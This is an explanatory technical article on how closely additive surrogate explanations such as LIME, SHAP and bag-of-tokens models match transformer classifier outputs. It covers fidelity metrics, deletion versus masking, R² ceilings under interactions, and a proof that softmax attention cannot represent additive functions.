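# How faithfully simple additive surrogate models reproduce transformer classifier outputs

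## Transformer classifiers and the surrogates fitted to them

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The smaller of the two versions of BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), has 110 million parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model classified a particular review as negative. Researchers therefore often fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and study that instead. A surrogate has to reproduce whatever the network returns, including its mistakes, rather than the true labels that an ordinary classifier learns from.

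Many surrogates for text are additive, meaning they give each token a weight and sum the weights to predict the network's output. How closely the sum can match that output depends on how the network combines tokens.

### From text to log-odds

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 of them for BERT). The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and does all later computation on these vectors. Finally, a classification head, usually a single linear layer, produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities that sum to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

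With two classes a single number carries the whole output. Call the logits l₁ and l₀. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the softmax total and leaves

log-odds = log [ p(class 1) / p(class 0) ] = l₁ − l₀

Logits of 1.5 and −1.0, for example, give log-odds of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92 for class 1. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance.

Sums suit log-odds because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a text starts at log-odds of 0 and two words each add 2. The log-odds go from 0 to 2 to 4, while the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98. On the probability scale, the second word adds about a quarter as much as the first because little room remains below 1. Anyone who fitted a sum to the probabilities would take this for an interaction, although there is none in the log-odds. An interaction is a part of the output that depends on tokens jointly and that no sum of single-token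 terms reproduces.

### Attention as a weighted average

Between the embeddings and the classification head lies a stack of layers. Within each layer tokens influence one another through attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer. An attention head works as follows. Three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update the token in slot r, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text and divides by the square root of the keys' dimension. This gives one raw score per token. A softmax then converts the raw scores into attention weights α, which are all positive and sum to 1, and the head's output for slot r is

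s = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where the v's are the value vectors. In other words, the output is a weighted average.

For example, suppose three tokens have raw scores of 0, 0.7 and 1.4. Their exponentials are about 1, 2 and 4, so their weights are about 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If their values (single numbers here, for simplicity) are 0, 1 and −2, the head returns their weighted average, about −0.86. Adding a fourth token with a raw score of 1.95, whose exponential is about 7, doubles the sum of the exponentials from 7 to 14. This halves the weight of each of the first three tokens, although their scores and values have not changed.

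A layer runs several heads in parallel (twelve in the smaller BERT), adds their combined output to the token's vector, and passes the result through a feed-forward block, which is two linear maps with a nonlinear step between them. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, so tokens affect one another only through the attention averages. The next layer repeats these steps on the updated vectors.

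*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a simplified classifier with one layer, no feed-forward block, and a linear map from the attention output to the score. Each head contributes a weighted average of one number per token. This would be a sum over tokens if the weights were constants, but every weight has the exponentials of all the tokens in its denominator, so one token's contribution shifts whenever another token changes. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this normalization to prove that softmax attention cannot compute a sum over tokens.

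BERT takes its answer from the first token, where its classification head sits, while OpenAI's GPT-2 takes it from the last. GPT-2 does this because a mask restricts each token's average to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's average covers the whole text. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used software version, the classifier uses the last token that is not padding (filler that brings texts to a common length).

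Positional embeddings also matter for additive surrogates. An unmasked average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a BERT-style attention layer alone has no information about word order. Transformers therefore add a positional embedding, a vector that depends on the token's position, to each token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues tried both fixed sine and cosine patterns and learned vectors, and found almost no difference in results.

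Some tokenizers also add fixed special tokens to every input. BERT puts a classification token (CLS) in front of each text and uses a separator token (SEP) to mark off sentences; the vector in the CLS slot goes to the classification head. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer adds no beginning-of-sequence token by default, so GPT-2 receives a one-token text as a single token, while BERT receives it with special tokens added. In an additive surrogate, a fixed special token contributes the same constant to every text, and the offset absorbs it. In the attention average, the token takes a share of the weight that varies with the rest of the text.

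### Two additive surrogates

The plainer of the two is the bag-of-tokens surrogate. It has an offset b and one weight per token, wherever the token stands:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₙ)

The position-aware additive surrogate, which some papers call a GAM (generalized additive model), has one weight per pair of token and slot:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

Setting all the wᵢ equal turns the second formula into the first. Whatever defeats the position-aware surrogate therefore defeats the bag-of-tokens surrogate too.

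Letting a token's weight depend on its position greatly increases the number of weights. In their synthetic experiments, Leemann and colleagues used a vocabulary of 10 words and texts of at most 30 words. Not counting the offset, the bag-of-tokens surrogate then needs 10 weights and the position-aware one needs 30 × 10 = 300. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes more than 51 million pairs, and most of those pairs will never occur in any set of texts that one could reasonably use for fitting.

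Additive models of text are much older than transformers. Naive Bayes, a classic classifier, assumes that the tokens of a text occur independently of each other once the class is known. Under that assumption the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log [ p(class 1) / p(class 0) ] + Σ log [ p(tᵢ | class 1) / p(tᵢ | class 0) ]

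The first term is the offset b and each term of the sum is a weight w(tᵢ), so Naive Bayes is a bag-of-tokens model. To get the weights, Leemann and colleagues, who use Naive Bayes for comparison on film reviews, count how often a word occurs in each class, add 40 to both counts so that rare words do not get extreme weights, and take the ratio. (Their formula for the weight omits the logarithm that the sum requires.) A word with 160 occurrences in positive reviews and 40 in negative ones would get log(200/80), or about 0.92. Naive Bayes is not a surrogate in the sense used here, because it learns from the labels rather than from another model's outputs. It does show that a sum is the right model when each word is a separate piece of evidence.

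### A test for additivity

One can check whether a classifier is additive without fitting a surrogate. If two texts differ only in slot i, where the first has token a and the second has token c, subtracting the first text's position-aware sum from the second's leaves only wᵢ(c) − wᵢ(a). So if a classifier is additive, replacing one token with another in a given slot must change the score by the same amount whatever the other tokens are. For a bag-of-tokens classifier, the change must also be the same in every slot.

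Four texts are enough for a test, and Leemann and colleagues report suitable rounded scores from a four-layer BERT. The last column below shows the additive model fitted to these four scores by ordinary least squares.

| Text | BERT's log-odds | Closest additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 1.85 |
| worst | −2.6 | −1.95 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 3.15 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 | −0.65 |

Replacing "perfect" with "worst" in the first position changes the score by −5.1 when the word stands alone and by −2.5 when another "perfect" follows. An additive classifier's score would change by the same amount in both cases. Rounding could account for at most 0.2 of the 2.6 gap. Text length cannot explain the gap either, because each comparison is between texts of equal length, so any adjustment for length would cancel.

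The best additive fit spreads the gap evenly, which leaves an error of 0.65 on each of the four texts. Position-specific weights do not help here, since the bag-of-tokens surrogate reaches the same fit with an offset of 0.55 and weights of 1.3 for "perfect" and −2.5 for "worst".

The order of the words in the mixed text is uncertain, because the paper lists it as "worst perfect" but writes out the additive prediction for "perfect worst". The conclusion is the same for either order. If the score of 0.0 belongs to "perfect worst", replacing "perfect" with "worst" gives "worst worst", which scores −2.5, so the change is again −2.5 when it should be −5.1.

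A failed test rules out an exact match between the surrogate and the classifier on any collection that contains the four texts. It is little help in estimating the typical error on ordinary reviews, which contain far more words and rarely consist of one repeated word. That error is measured by fidelity, which is how close the surrogate's outputs are to the classifier's on a stated set of inputs.

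### Global and local surrogates

People choose the inputs a surrogate must match in two different ways. A global surrogate has to match the classifier over many texts with a single set of weights. To fit theirs, Leemann and colleagues sampled 10,000 new texts from the ten-word vocabulary and regressed the trained transformer's log-odds on the word counts.

A local surrogate has to match the classifier only on altered versions of one text, and it gets new weights for every text. The best-known example is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes how LIME works on text. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, randomly choosing how many words to remove from each copy and then which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model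 that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. When LIME removes a word, it removes every occurrence, so in this form it never compares a text that contains "perfect" once with a text that contains it twice.

The version of LIME that Ribeiro and colleagues describe also fits the class probability rather than the log-odds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that logits are a more natural target for an unbounded sum because they are also unbounded, but the weights then describe changes in logits, which are further removed from the classifier's decision than changes in probability. One could also pass the sum through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps log-odds to probabilities, and compare the result with the classifier's probability. With two classes, this surrogate is still a sum in log-odds, and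 only the penalty for errors differs. The choice of target affects comparisons between published errors, because the error of a sum fitted to probabilities reflects the curvature of the sigmoid as well as real interactions between words.

Local surrogates are easier to make faithful than global ones. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that global faithfulness implies local faithfulness, but not the reverse. For a local surrogate, the additivity test becomes whether deleting a token lowers the score by the same amount regardless of which other tokens have already been deleted.

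### Explicit and implicit surrogates

LIME is an explicit surrogate because it fits a linear model and reports that model's weights. Many other methods give each token a score without presenting the scores as a model, but users tend to read a score of 1.3 as "removing this token lowers the output by 1.3". Leemann and colleagues call this an implicit linear model. Under this reading, the errors are as measurable as LIME's.

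*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most prominent case, which assigns each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. For a text, the Shapley value of token i is the average change in the classifier's score when token i is added, taken over every order in which the tokens can be added one at a time. These values plus the score of the empty input add up exactly to the classifier's score for the full text, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Local accuracy guarantees a match only for the full and empty texts, so the sum for a partial text can still differ from the classifier's score.

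The BERT scores above illustrate the point, assuming the empty text scores 0. In "worst perfect", the word "worst" changes the score by −2.6 when added to the empty text and by −2.5 when added to "perfect", so its Shapley value is the average, −2.55. The Shapley value of "perfect" is 2.55. Removing "worst" should then raise the score from 0 to 2.55, which is close to the actual score of 2.5 for "perfect" alone. In "perfect perfect", each word has a Shapley value of 1.25, so removing one should lower the score from 2.5 to 1.25, but the score stays at 2.5. The same classifier can thus look additive around one text and far from additive around another.

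Lundberg and Lee also show that the two groups are closely related. They write LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs) in the same form, as a constant plus one term for each feature present. Their Kernel SHAP procedure computes Shapley values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

Gradient scores fit the implicit reading less well. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, and deleting a word is a larger change. If gradient scores predict the effects of deletions badly, that is a reason not to use them as predictions, but they may still rank the words sensibly. Attention weights fit even less well because they are never negative, so they cannot show that a word lowers the score. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they compared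 identified the word "questionable" in a review as highly significant, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input gave it a negative score.

### What depends on the match

One use of a surrogate is to predict how the classifier will behave when the text changes, for instance whether it would still label a review negative without a certain word. Ranking the words correctly is not enough for this, because the surrogate's outputs have to be close to the classifier's on the altered texts.

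Surrogates can also be used for recovery, which means learning something about the data. If the true relation between words and labels is additive and the classifier has learned it, an additive surrogate fitted to the classifier should return the true weights. This works for simple classifiers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for a model that is linear in TF-IDF (word counts that give rare words more weight), LIME returns each coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value, up to a constant factor of roughly 1.36 and small error terms. Leemann and colleagues stress recovery for scientific uses such as drug discovery, where the classifier is only a means of finding the relation behind the data. Recovery requires the classifier to capture the relation in the data and the surrogate to capture the classifier. If a transformer cannot represent a sum, it fails the first requirement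 even when the data are perfectly additive, and a surrogate that copied it exactly would describe a relation that is not in the data.

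## What fidelity means and how it is measured

Measuring fidelity means comparing a surrogate's outputs with a classifier's on a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of surrogate. The same additive surrogate can match a classifier closely on lightly edited texts and poorly on heavily edited ones. Which of two surrogates is more faithful can also change with the inputs, so a claim of high fidelity is incomplete without a description of the inputs used.

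### Mean squared error and R²

Write F(t) for the classifier's log-odds on text t and F̂(t) for the surrogate's prediction. The mean squared error (MSE) over N texts is

MSE = (1/N) Σ [F̂(tⱼ) − F(tⱼ)]²

The texts are usually a random sample, so the MSE estimates the average squared error over the distribution they come from. Its square root is in log-odds. An MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 log-odds, which is enough to change a probability of 0.50 to 0.62.

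Whether 0.25 is a lot depends on how much the classifier's output varies. R² takes this into account by dividing the squared error by the variation of the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, which presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs, compute it over masked versions of one text:

R² = 1 − Σ [f̂(m) − f(m)]² / Σ [f(m) − f̄]²

Here m runs over all 2ⁿ ways of masking a text of n words, f(m) is the classifier's output on the masked text, f̂(m) is the surrogate's prediction, and f̄ is the mean output. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts f̄ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

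Because 2ⁿ is far too many texts to run, Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per text, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000. Each mask hides each word with probability 1/2. Both papers then average R² over many texts. R² has no lower limit, so a few texts with very negative values can dominate the average. In the *SPEX* results, one interaction method averages 0.81 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words and −711 on reviews of 16 to 31 words.

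R² can be high even when a classifier fails the additivity test by a wide margin, as the four BERT scores from that test show. The closest additive fit is off by 0.65 on every text, so its MSE is 0.42. The variance of the four scores is 4.46, so the fit has an R² of 0.91, which means it accounts for about nine tenths of the variation in the scores.

For film reviews, both papers compute R² on the positive-class logit rather than the log-odds. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can vary in ways that don't affect the classification. If the two logits are always negatives of each other, the log-odds are twice the positive-class logit and R² is the same for either measure. Otherwise, the two R² values can differ.

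### Errors in the predicted change

Instead of comparing outputs, one can compare changes in output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the expected squared gap between the change that an explanation predicts and the change that actually occurs. Their definition covers any perturbation of a numerical input. For removing tokens from a text t it becomes

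infidelity = E { [ Σ φᵢ − ( F(t) − F(t without the removed tokens) ) ]² }

where the sum runs over the removed tokens, φᵢ is the score of token i, and E is the average over random choices of what to remove. Leemann and colleagues use a test of this kind: they delete up to ten random tokens from a review and report the MSE between the predicted and the observed change. The offset plays no part here. A surrogate whose predictions are all too high by 1 has an MSE of 1 but an infidelity of 0.

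Yeh and colleagues prove that the scores with the lowest infidelity depend on the distribution of the perturbations, and that several well-known methods each have the lowest infidelity under a different distribution. If the perturbation is a tiny change to one input, the best scores are the gradients. If it removes one feature at a time, the best score for each feature is the resulting drop in output, a method known as occlusion. For one particular distribution of random masks, the best scores are Shapley values. Leemann and colleagues credit Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) with a related result, that common explanation methods amount to fitting a simpler function to the classifier near the input.

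Occlusion, which deletes one token at a time, is a lenient test. A text of n tokens allows n single deletions, and an additive surrogate has n weights, so it can match the effect of each deletion exactly and have an infidelity of 0 for any classifier, however strongly the words interact. Interactions can only affect the result when a test removes at least two tokens at once.

### Which inputs people use

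For global surrogates, the obvious test inputs are new texts from the distribution the classifier was trained on. Leemann and colleagues use such texts, which vary in length around a mean of 15 words and draw on their ten-word vocabulary. The test then covers differences in length, word order and repetition in proportion to how often they occur in the data.

Deleting up to ten tokens keeps the input close to a real review. In a 200-word review, this usually leaves most of the evidence in place, so the output may hardly change and the MSE can be small for any reasonable surrogate. A useful baseline is a surrogate that always predicts no change. Its MSE is the mean squared change in the output, and other surrogates should have a much lower MSE.

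Uniform masking changes the text much more than deleting up to ten tokens does. In a text of 100 words, about 96% of the masks hide between 40 and 60 words, and the chance that a mask hides ten or fewer is less than one in 10¹⁶. For such a text, the two methods share almost no inputs, even if masking a word is treated as equivalent to deleting it, so good results on one are little evidence of good results on the other.

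Two-token sequences take the least compute to run. Leemann and colleagues use random pairs of tokens from a review to fit the faster version of SLALOM, their surrogate that averages instead of adding. Each token in a pair makes up half the text and has a large effect, while the rest of the review has none. Pairs also all have the same length. If a classifier took the plain average of its tokens' values, its output on every pair would be v₁/2 + v₂/2, a sum that an additive surrogate would fit perfectly. The misfit would appear only when the test included texts of other lengths.

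Surrogates also differ in the inputs used to fit them, which can bias a comparison. Leemann and colleagues fit the more accurate version of SLALOM to copies of a review with up to five tokens deleted and test it on copies with up to ten deleted. LIME fits its weights to copies with almost any number of words deleted. Any advantage SLALOM shows in that test could come partly from being fitted to inputs that resemble the test inputs.

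### Deletion and masking

Deleting a word and masking it with a placeholder can have quite different effects on a model that averages word values. If three words have values 3, 0 and 0 and equal attention weights, the average is 1. Deleting one of the neutral words raises the average to 1.5, because the total is now divided by two instead of three. Masking that word with a placeholder that has value 0 and the same attention weight leaves the average at 1.

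With such a placeholder the model always divides by the original number of slots:

masked output = (sum of the visible words' values) / n

This is exactly additive under masking, so a sum would reach an R² of 1. Under deletion, the divisor is the number of words left, so no sum fits all the results. For example, if each word in "perfect perfect" has a value of 2.5, masking one word halves the output to 1.25, while deleting one leaves it at 2.5.

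A real placeholder may have a nonzero value and may receive more or less attention than the word it replaces. In deeper layers, it also alters the vectors of its neighbours. A placeholder that received almost no attention would act much like a deletion. Unlike masking, deletion also moves every later token to an earlier position.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, apply both operations to a fragment of a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They remove "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the words that an attribution method had ranked highest. The probability of the positive class falls from about 99% to 71.7% (log-odds 0.93) when the unknown-word token replaces these words, and to 88.0% (log-odds 1.99) when they are deleted. No single set of weights could predict both results, so anyone reporting a fidelity score has to specify which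 operation it refers to.

### The ceiling for additive surrogates

Under uniform masking one can calculate the best R² that any additive surrogate could reach. Give each word a variable zᵢ that is +1 when the word is visible and −1 when a placeholder hides it. Any output on the 2ⁿ masks then has the form

f = F₀ + Σ Fᵢzᵢ + Σ Fᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + … 

with one coefficient for every subset of words. This is the Fourier transform on which *SPEX* relies. When every mask is equally likely, each product of z's averages to 0, and so does the product of any two different terms. The cross terms therefore drop out of the variance, which is just the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant F₀.

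An additive surrogate has only the constant and the single-z terms. Kang and colleagues show that the squared error of a surrogate splits into two parts: the squared gaps between its coefficients and the classifier's for the terms it contains, and the squares of the classifier's coefficients for the terms it lacks. Fitting can reduce the first part to zero and has no effect on the second. It follows that

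highest additive R² = (sum of squared first-order coefficients) / (sum of all squared coefficients except F₀²)

or, in words, the share of the variance in first-order terms.

Suppose the output is 1 when two particular words are both visible and 0 otherwise. Since (1 + z)/2 is 1 for a visible word and 0 for a hidden one,

f = (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)/4 = 1/4 + z₁/4 + z₂/4 + z₁z₂/4

Three coefficients of equal size contribute to the variance, and two of them are first-order, so an additive surrogate can explain at most 2/3 of the variance. If the output requires three words, expanding the product gives seven coefficients of equal size, three of them first-order, and the ceiling is 3/7. For n words the ceiling is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 4/15 for four words and about 0.01 for ten.

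The figures are the same when any one of the n words is enough. In that case f is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − zᵢ)/2, and that product has the same coefficients as before apart from their signs. The text "perfect perfect" is an example if the empty text scores 0, because one "perfect" gives the same log-odds as two. The best sum for this text reaches 2/3.

Exclusive-or is the worst case for an additive surrogate. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is visible and 0 otherwise, then f = (1 − z₁z₂)/2. This function has no first-order terms, so the best additive surrogate is the constant 1/2, and its R² is 0.

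Words with separate additive effects raise these ceilings, while words that have no effect on the output leave them unchanged. For example, a text might contain the pair that must appear together and ten other words, each of which raises the output by 1 whatever else is visible. The ten words contribute 2.5 to the variance, while the interaction between the pair still contributes only 1/16, so the ceiling rises from 0.67 to 0.98. A long text can therefore have a high R² even when a few of its words interact strongly.

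A low R² can have causes other than interactions, such as fitting with too few masks. Butler and colleagues increased the number of masks used to fit LASSO, an additive regression that sets small weights to zero, and found that its R² levelled off. This plateau suggests that the fit is close to the best an additive model can achieve, and that most of the remaining error comes from interactions.

### How the ceiling moves with the amount of masking

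The R² ceiling is the same for "both words needed" and "either word enough" only when masks hide half the words. If each word stays visible with probability p, the ceiling is 2p/(1 + p) when the output needs both words and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) when either is enough. The MSE of the best additive surrogate is p²(1 − p)² in both cases.

| Probability that a word is visible | Highest R², both needed | Highest R², either enough | MSE of the best sum |
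|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.008 |

When either of two words is enough for an output of 1, light masking seldom hides both, so the output is almost always 1. Most of its small variation comes from the rare masks that do hide both. An additive surrogate misses most of that variation, so its R² is low, but its MSE is also very low because the output varies so little. The same surrogate on the same classifier can therefore have both a low MSE and a low R² under light masking. When the output is 1 only if both words are present, hiding either one changes it, and an additive surrogate captures that well.

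### Why Shapley values can score below zero

Shapley values add up to the output on the full text, so an R² below 0 looks like a contradiction at first. However, R² under uniform masking gives the full text the same weight as any other mask, and Shapley values solve a fitting problem with very different weights. In the version that Yeh and colleagues give, the weight of a mask that removes k of n words is proportional to

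(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For a text of ten words, masks that remove or keep exactly one word get 39% of the total weight. Under uniform masking they make up 2% of all masks. As k approaches 0 or n the formula divides by zero, which corresponds to requiring an exact match on the full and the empty text.

Suppose a classifier's output is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word then has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the additive surrogate with the lowest squared error under uniform masking has a weight of 1/4 per word and an offset of −1/4.

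| Words visible | Number of masks | Output | Best sum under uniform masking | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The Shapley values match the true output on the full and the empty text but not on the six masks in between, and their R² is −0.90. The other surrogate has the highest R² an additive surrogate can reach here, 3/7, but it predicts 0.5 for the full text, where the true output is 1. With ten required words instead of three, the R² of the Shapley values is about −280, because the output is 0 on all but one of the 1,024 masks and the Shapley values predict around 0.5 on most of them.

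Kang and colleagues find negative R² for SHAP on film reviews of 32 words or more, which they consider unsurprising because Shapley values are not designed to match the model's outputs on masked texts. Some of the shortfall on long reviews may also be estimation error, since Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the possible masks. Either way, a negative R² counts against using Shapley values to predict outputs on half-masked texts, but not against using them to divide up the score of one text.

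### Scores that use only the ranking

Many evaluations of explanations report numbers that resemble fidelity but ignore the size of the weights. The most common is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). One ranks the tokens by their scores, removes them one at a time from the top, and records how far the probability of the originally predicted class has fallen after each step. As Crothers and colleagues write it,

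AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top k tokens) ] ⟩

where k runs from 1 to L, the number of tokens to remove, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all texts. A high value is good for deletion. In the insertion version one adds the top-ranked tokens step by step, and the class probability should rise quickly. Leemann and colleagues report both versions and note that the measure considers only the ranking.

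Two surrogates that rank the words identically always get the same AOPC, even if their errors differ greatly. For example, a classifier could be additive on the text "superb funny long", with weights of 2, 1 and −1 and no offset. Surrogate A has exactly these weights, and surrogate B has 4, 2 and −2. Both rank "superb" first and "funny" second. Removing the two words in that order takes the classifier's log-odds from 2 to 0 to −1 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.50 to 0.27, so the AOPC with L = 2 is 0.33 for both surrogates. Over the eight possible masks, A has an MSE of 0 and an R² of 1, while B has an MSE of 2.5 and an R² of −0.67. Surrogates with almost the same error can also rank words differently, because a negligible error can swap two words with nearly equal weights.

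"Fidelity" sometimes refers to a score for an explanation's ranking of tokens by importance. Crothers and colleagues mask tokens from the top of the ranking until the predicted class changes, and define fidelity as 1 minus the average share of tokens this takes. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, a BERT classifier scores 30.4% and a RoBERTa classifier (a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure) scores 11.8%, although they classify almost equally well. Masking never changed RoBERTa's prediction on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment should rarely make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score may reflect sensible behaviour. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such measures can compare explanations of one model but should not be used to compare models.

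Leemann and colleagues compute the rank correlation between a surrogate's scores and Naive Bayes weights. This is even further from measuring fidelity, because the weights come from the labels. If the classifier has learned something other than word counts, the scores of a surrogate that copies it exactly should correlate imperfectly with those weights.

Agreement with human annotation has the same weakness. Leemann and colleagues use restaurant reviews in which annotators marked the words that mattered, and calculate how often a marked token gets a higher absolute score than an unmarked one. This tests whether an explanation looks plausible to people. If a classifier relied on the name of a restaurant, a faithful surrogate would score poorly and an unfaithful one might score better.

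### Masked texts as unusual inputs

One objection to every measure that removes words is that the classifier never saw texts with missing words in training. Its output for a review with half the words removed may be close to arbitrary, and if so, a surrogate's failure to match that output may not matter.

Crothers and colleagues offer evidence for the premise. They took the vectors from the second-to-last layer of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, averaged them over each text, and measured how far the texts moved from the centre of the original data as they masked more tokens. The distance grew in every case. In the film-review fragment above, also masking "The" and "and" leaves only "words", yet the probability of the positive class goes back up from 71.7% to 94.8%. The shift in the vectors does not prove that the outputs are meaningless, and Crothers and colleagues say only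 that it likely explains the inconsistent behaviour they observed.

How serious the objection is depends on what the surrogate is for. If users read a score as the effect of deleting a word, the right standard is the classifier's real output on the shortened text, even if that text is odd. If they want to know how the classifier treats ordinary reviews, heavy masking is a poor test and light deletion is better. In the same experiment, masking a couple of tokens in the longer Wikipedia comments had a relatively minor effect on their vectors, which supports using light deletion. The objection applies most strongly to uniform masking, because it hides about half of every text.

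Synthetic data avoid part of the problem. Leemann and colleagues draw each word independently, so deleting a word from one of their texts leaves a text that the same procedure could have generated. But the procedure would produce a two-word text only about four times in ten million, so tests on "perfect" and "perfect perfect" are far outside the training range for a classifier trained on these data.

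Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts with randomly masked words, so that masked texts are no longer unusual to it. Its outputs on them should then be less erratic, but the fidelity score applies to the retrained classifier, which may combine words differently from the one people use.

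## The argument that softmax attention cannot add

The four BERT scores in the additivity test show that one trained classifier is not additive. Leemann and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) claim more broadly that, apart from trivial cases, no choice of weights would make a transformer additive. If so, no additive surrogate could match a transformer exactly. Their proof is correct for the network they analyse, but that network lacks the positional embeddings and fixed special tokens that BERT has.

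### The proposition and its exceptions

According to Proposition 4.1, no one-layer transformer, with or without a causal mask, computes a position-aware sum b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ) on every text of 1 to C tokens. The proposition assumes that C is at least 2 and that at least one token has a nonzero weight in some position after the first.

The condition on the weights allows two exceptions. If all the weights are zero, the sum is the constant b. If only the weights in the first slot are nonzero, the sum depends on the first token alone. In a bag-of-tokens model, each token has the same weight in every slot, so the constant is the only exception.

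A BERT-style layer can compute a function of the first token because it takes its answer from the first slot and adds the attention output to that slot's own vector. A GPT-style layer takes its answer from the last slot. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that in a single causal layer without positional embeddings, swapping earlier tokens does not change the last slot's output. Such a layer gives "good bad film" and "bad good film" the same score, so it cannot base its answer on the first word. So although the proposition rules out everything except the two exceptions, it does not guarantee that every transformer can compute them.

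In the other direction, no additive model is equivalent to a transformer whose output is neither constant nor determined by the first token (Corollary 4.2). This is the direction that matters for surrogates, because their users start with a given transformer and look for a sum that matches it.

### The proof

Choose a token, say "perfect", with a nonzero weight in some slot j after the first, and consider the text of k copies of that token.

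1. Without positional embeddings, all the copies have the same embedding e. They therefore have the same query, the same key and the same value vector v.
2. All the copies get the same raw score s, so the softmax gives each of them a weight of exp(s) / (k · exp(s)) = 1/k.
3. The head returns v/k + v/k + … + v/k, with k terms, which is v.
4. Everything after the attention step depends on two vectors only: the embedding e in the slot that supplies the answer, and the head's output v. Neither depends on k, so the log-odds are the same for every k.
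5. The additive model's output changes by wⱼ("perfect") when the text grows from j − 1 copies to j. This weight is not zero, so the sum differs between two texts to which the transformer gives the same score.

For example, with a weight of 1.5 in every slot and no offset, the additive model gives 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 for one, two and three copies, while the transformer returns the same number for all three. The transformer's output stays the same only because of the division in step 2. A head that added the value vectors without normalizing the weights would return a multiple of v that grew with k.

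Letting the additive model's offset depend on the length of the text doesn't help either. Subtracting the score for k copies of "worst" from the score for k copies of "perfect" cancels the offset. The transformer's difference is the same for every k, so to match it, the additive model must give the two words equal weights in every slot after the first. The same holds for any other pair of words, which again leaves only functions of the first token.

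### Several heads, causal masks and many layers

The argument also holds with multiple heads. Each head has its own scores and value vectors but still averages k identical vectors, so the later steps receive one fixed vector per head instead of one in total.

With a causal mask, attention at position i averages over only the first i tokens. If all the tokens are identical, each of these gets a weight of 1/i, and the average is still v at every position, including the last.

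Corollary 4.3 extends the result to any number of layers by induction. All slots enter the first layer with the same vector, whatever the value of k, so they all leave it with the same vector, again independent of k. The second layer therefore receives k copies of a single vector, and the argument repeats up to the classification head. Real transformers also apply layer normalization, which Leemann and colleagues leave out of their formulas. It rescales each token's vector separately, so identical vectors would stay identical.

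Irie explains that causal models with two or more layers can detect word order without positional embeddings, because each position averages over a different set of tokens and later layers can use the differences. The proof still holds because these averages are all equal when a text repeats one token.

Without a causal mask, the failure extends well beyond repeated single words. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) observes that writing any text twice in a row leaves the output unchanged, because duplicating every term leaves an average the same. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) illustrates the point with the strings "10" and "1100", which have different numbers of ones but the same proportion. An additive model's score, apart from the offset, doubles when the text is repeated. Transformers of this kind cannot compute that sum of token weights because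 their output depends only on proportions.

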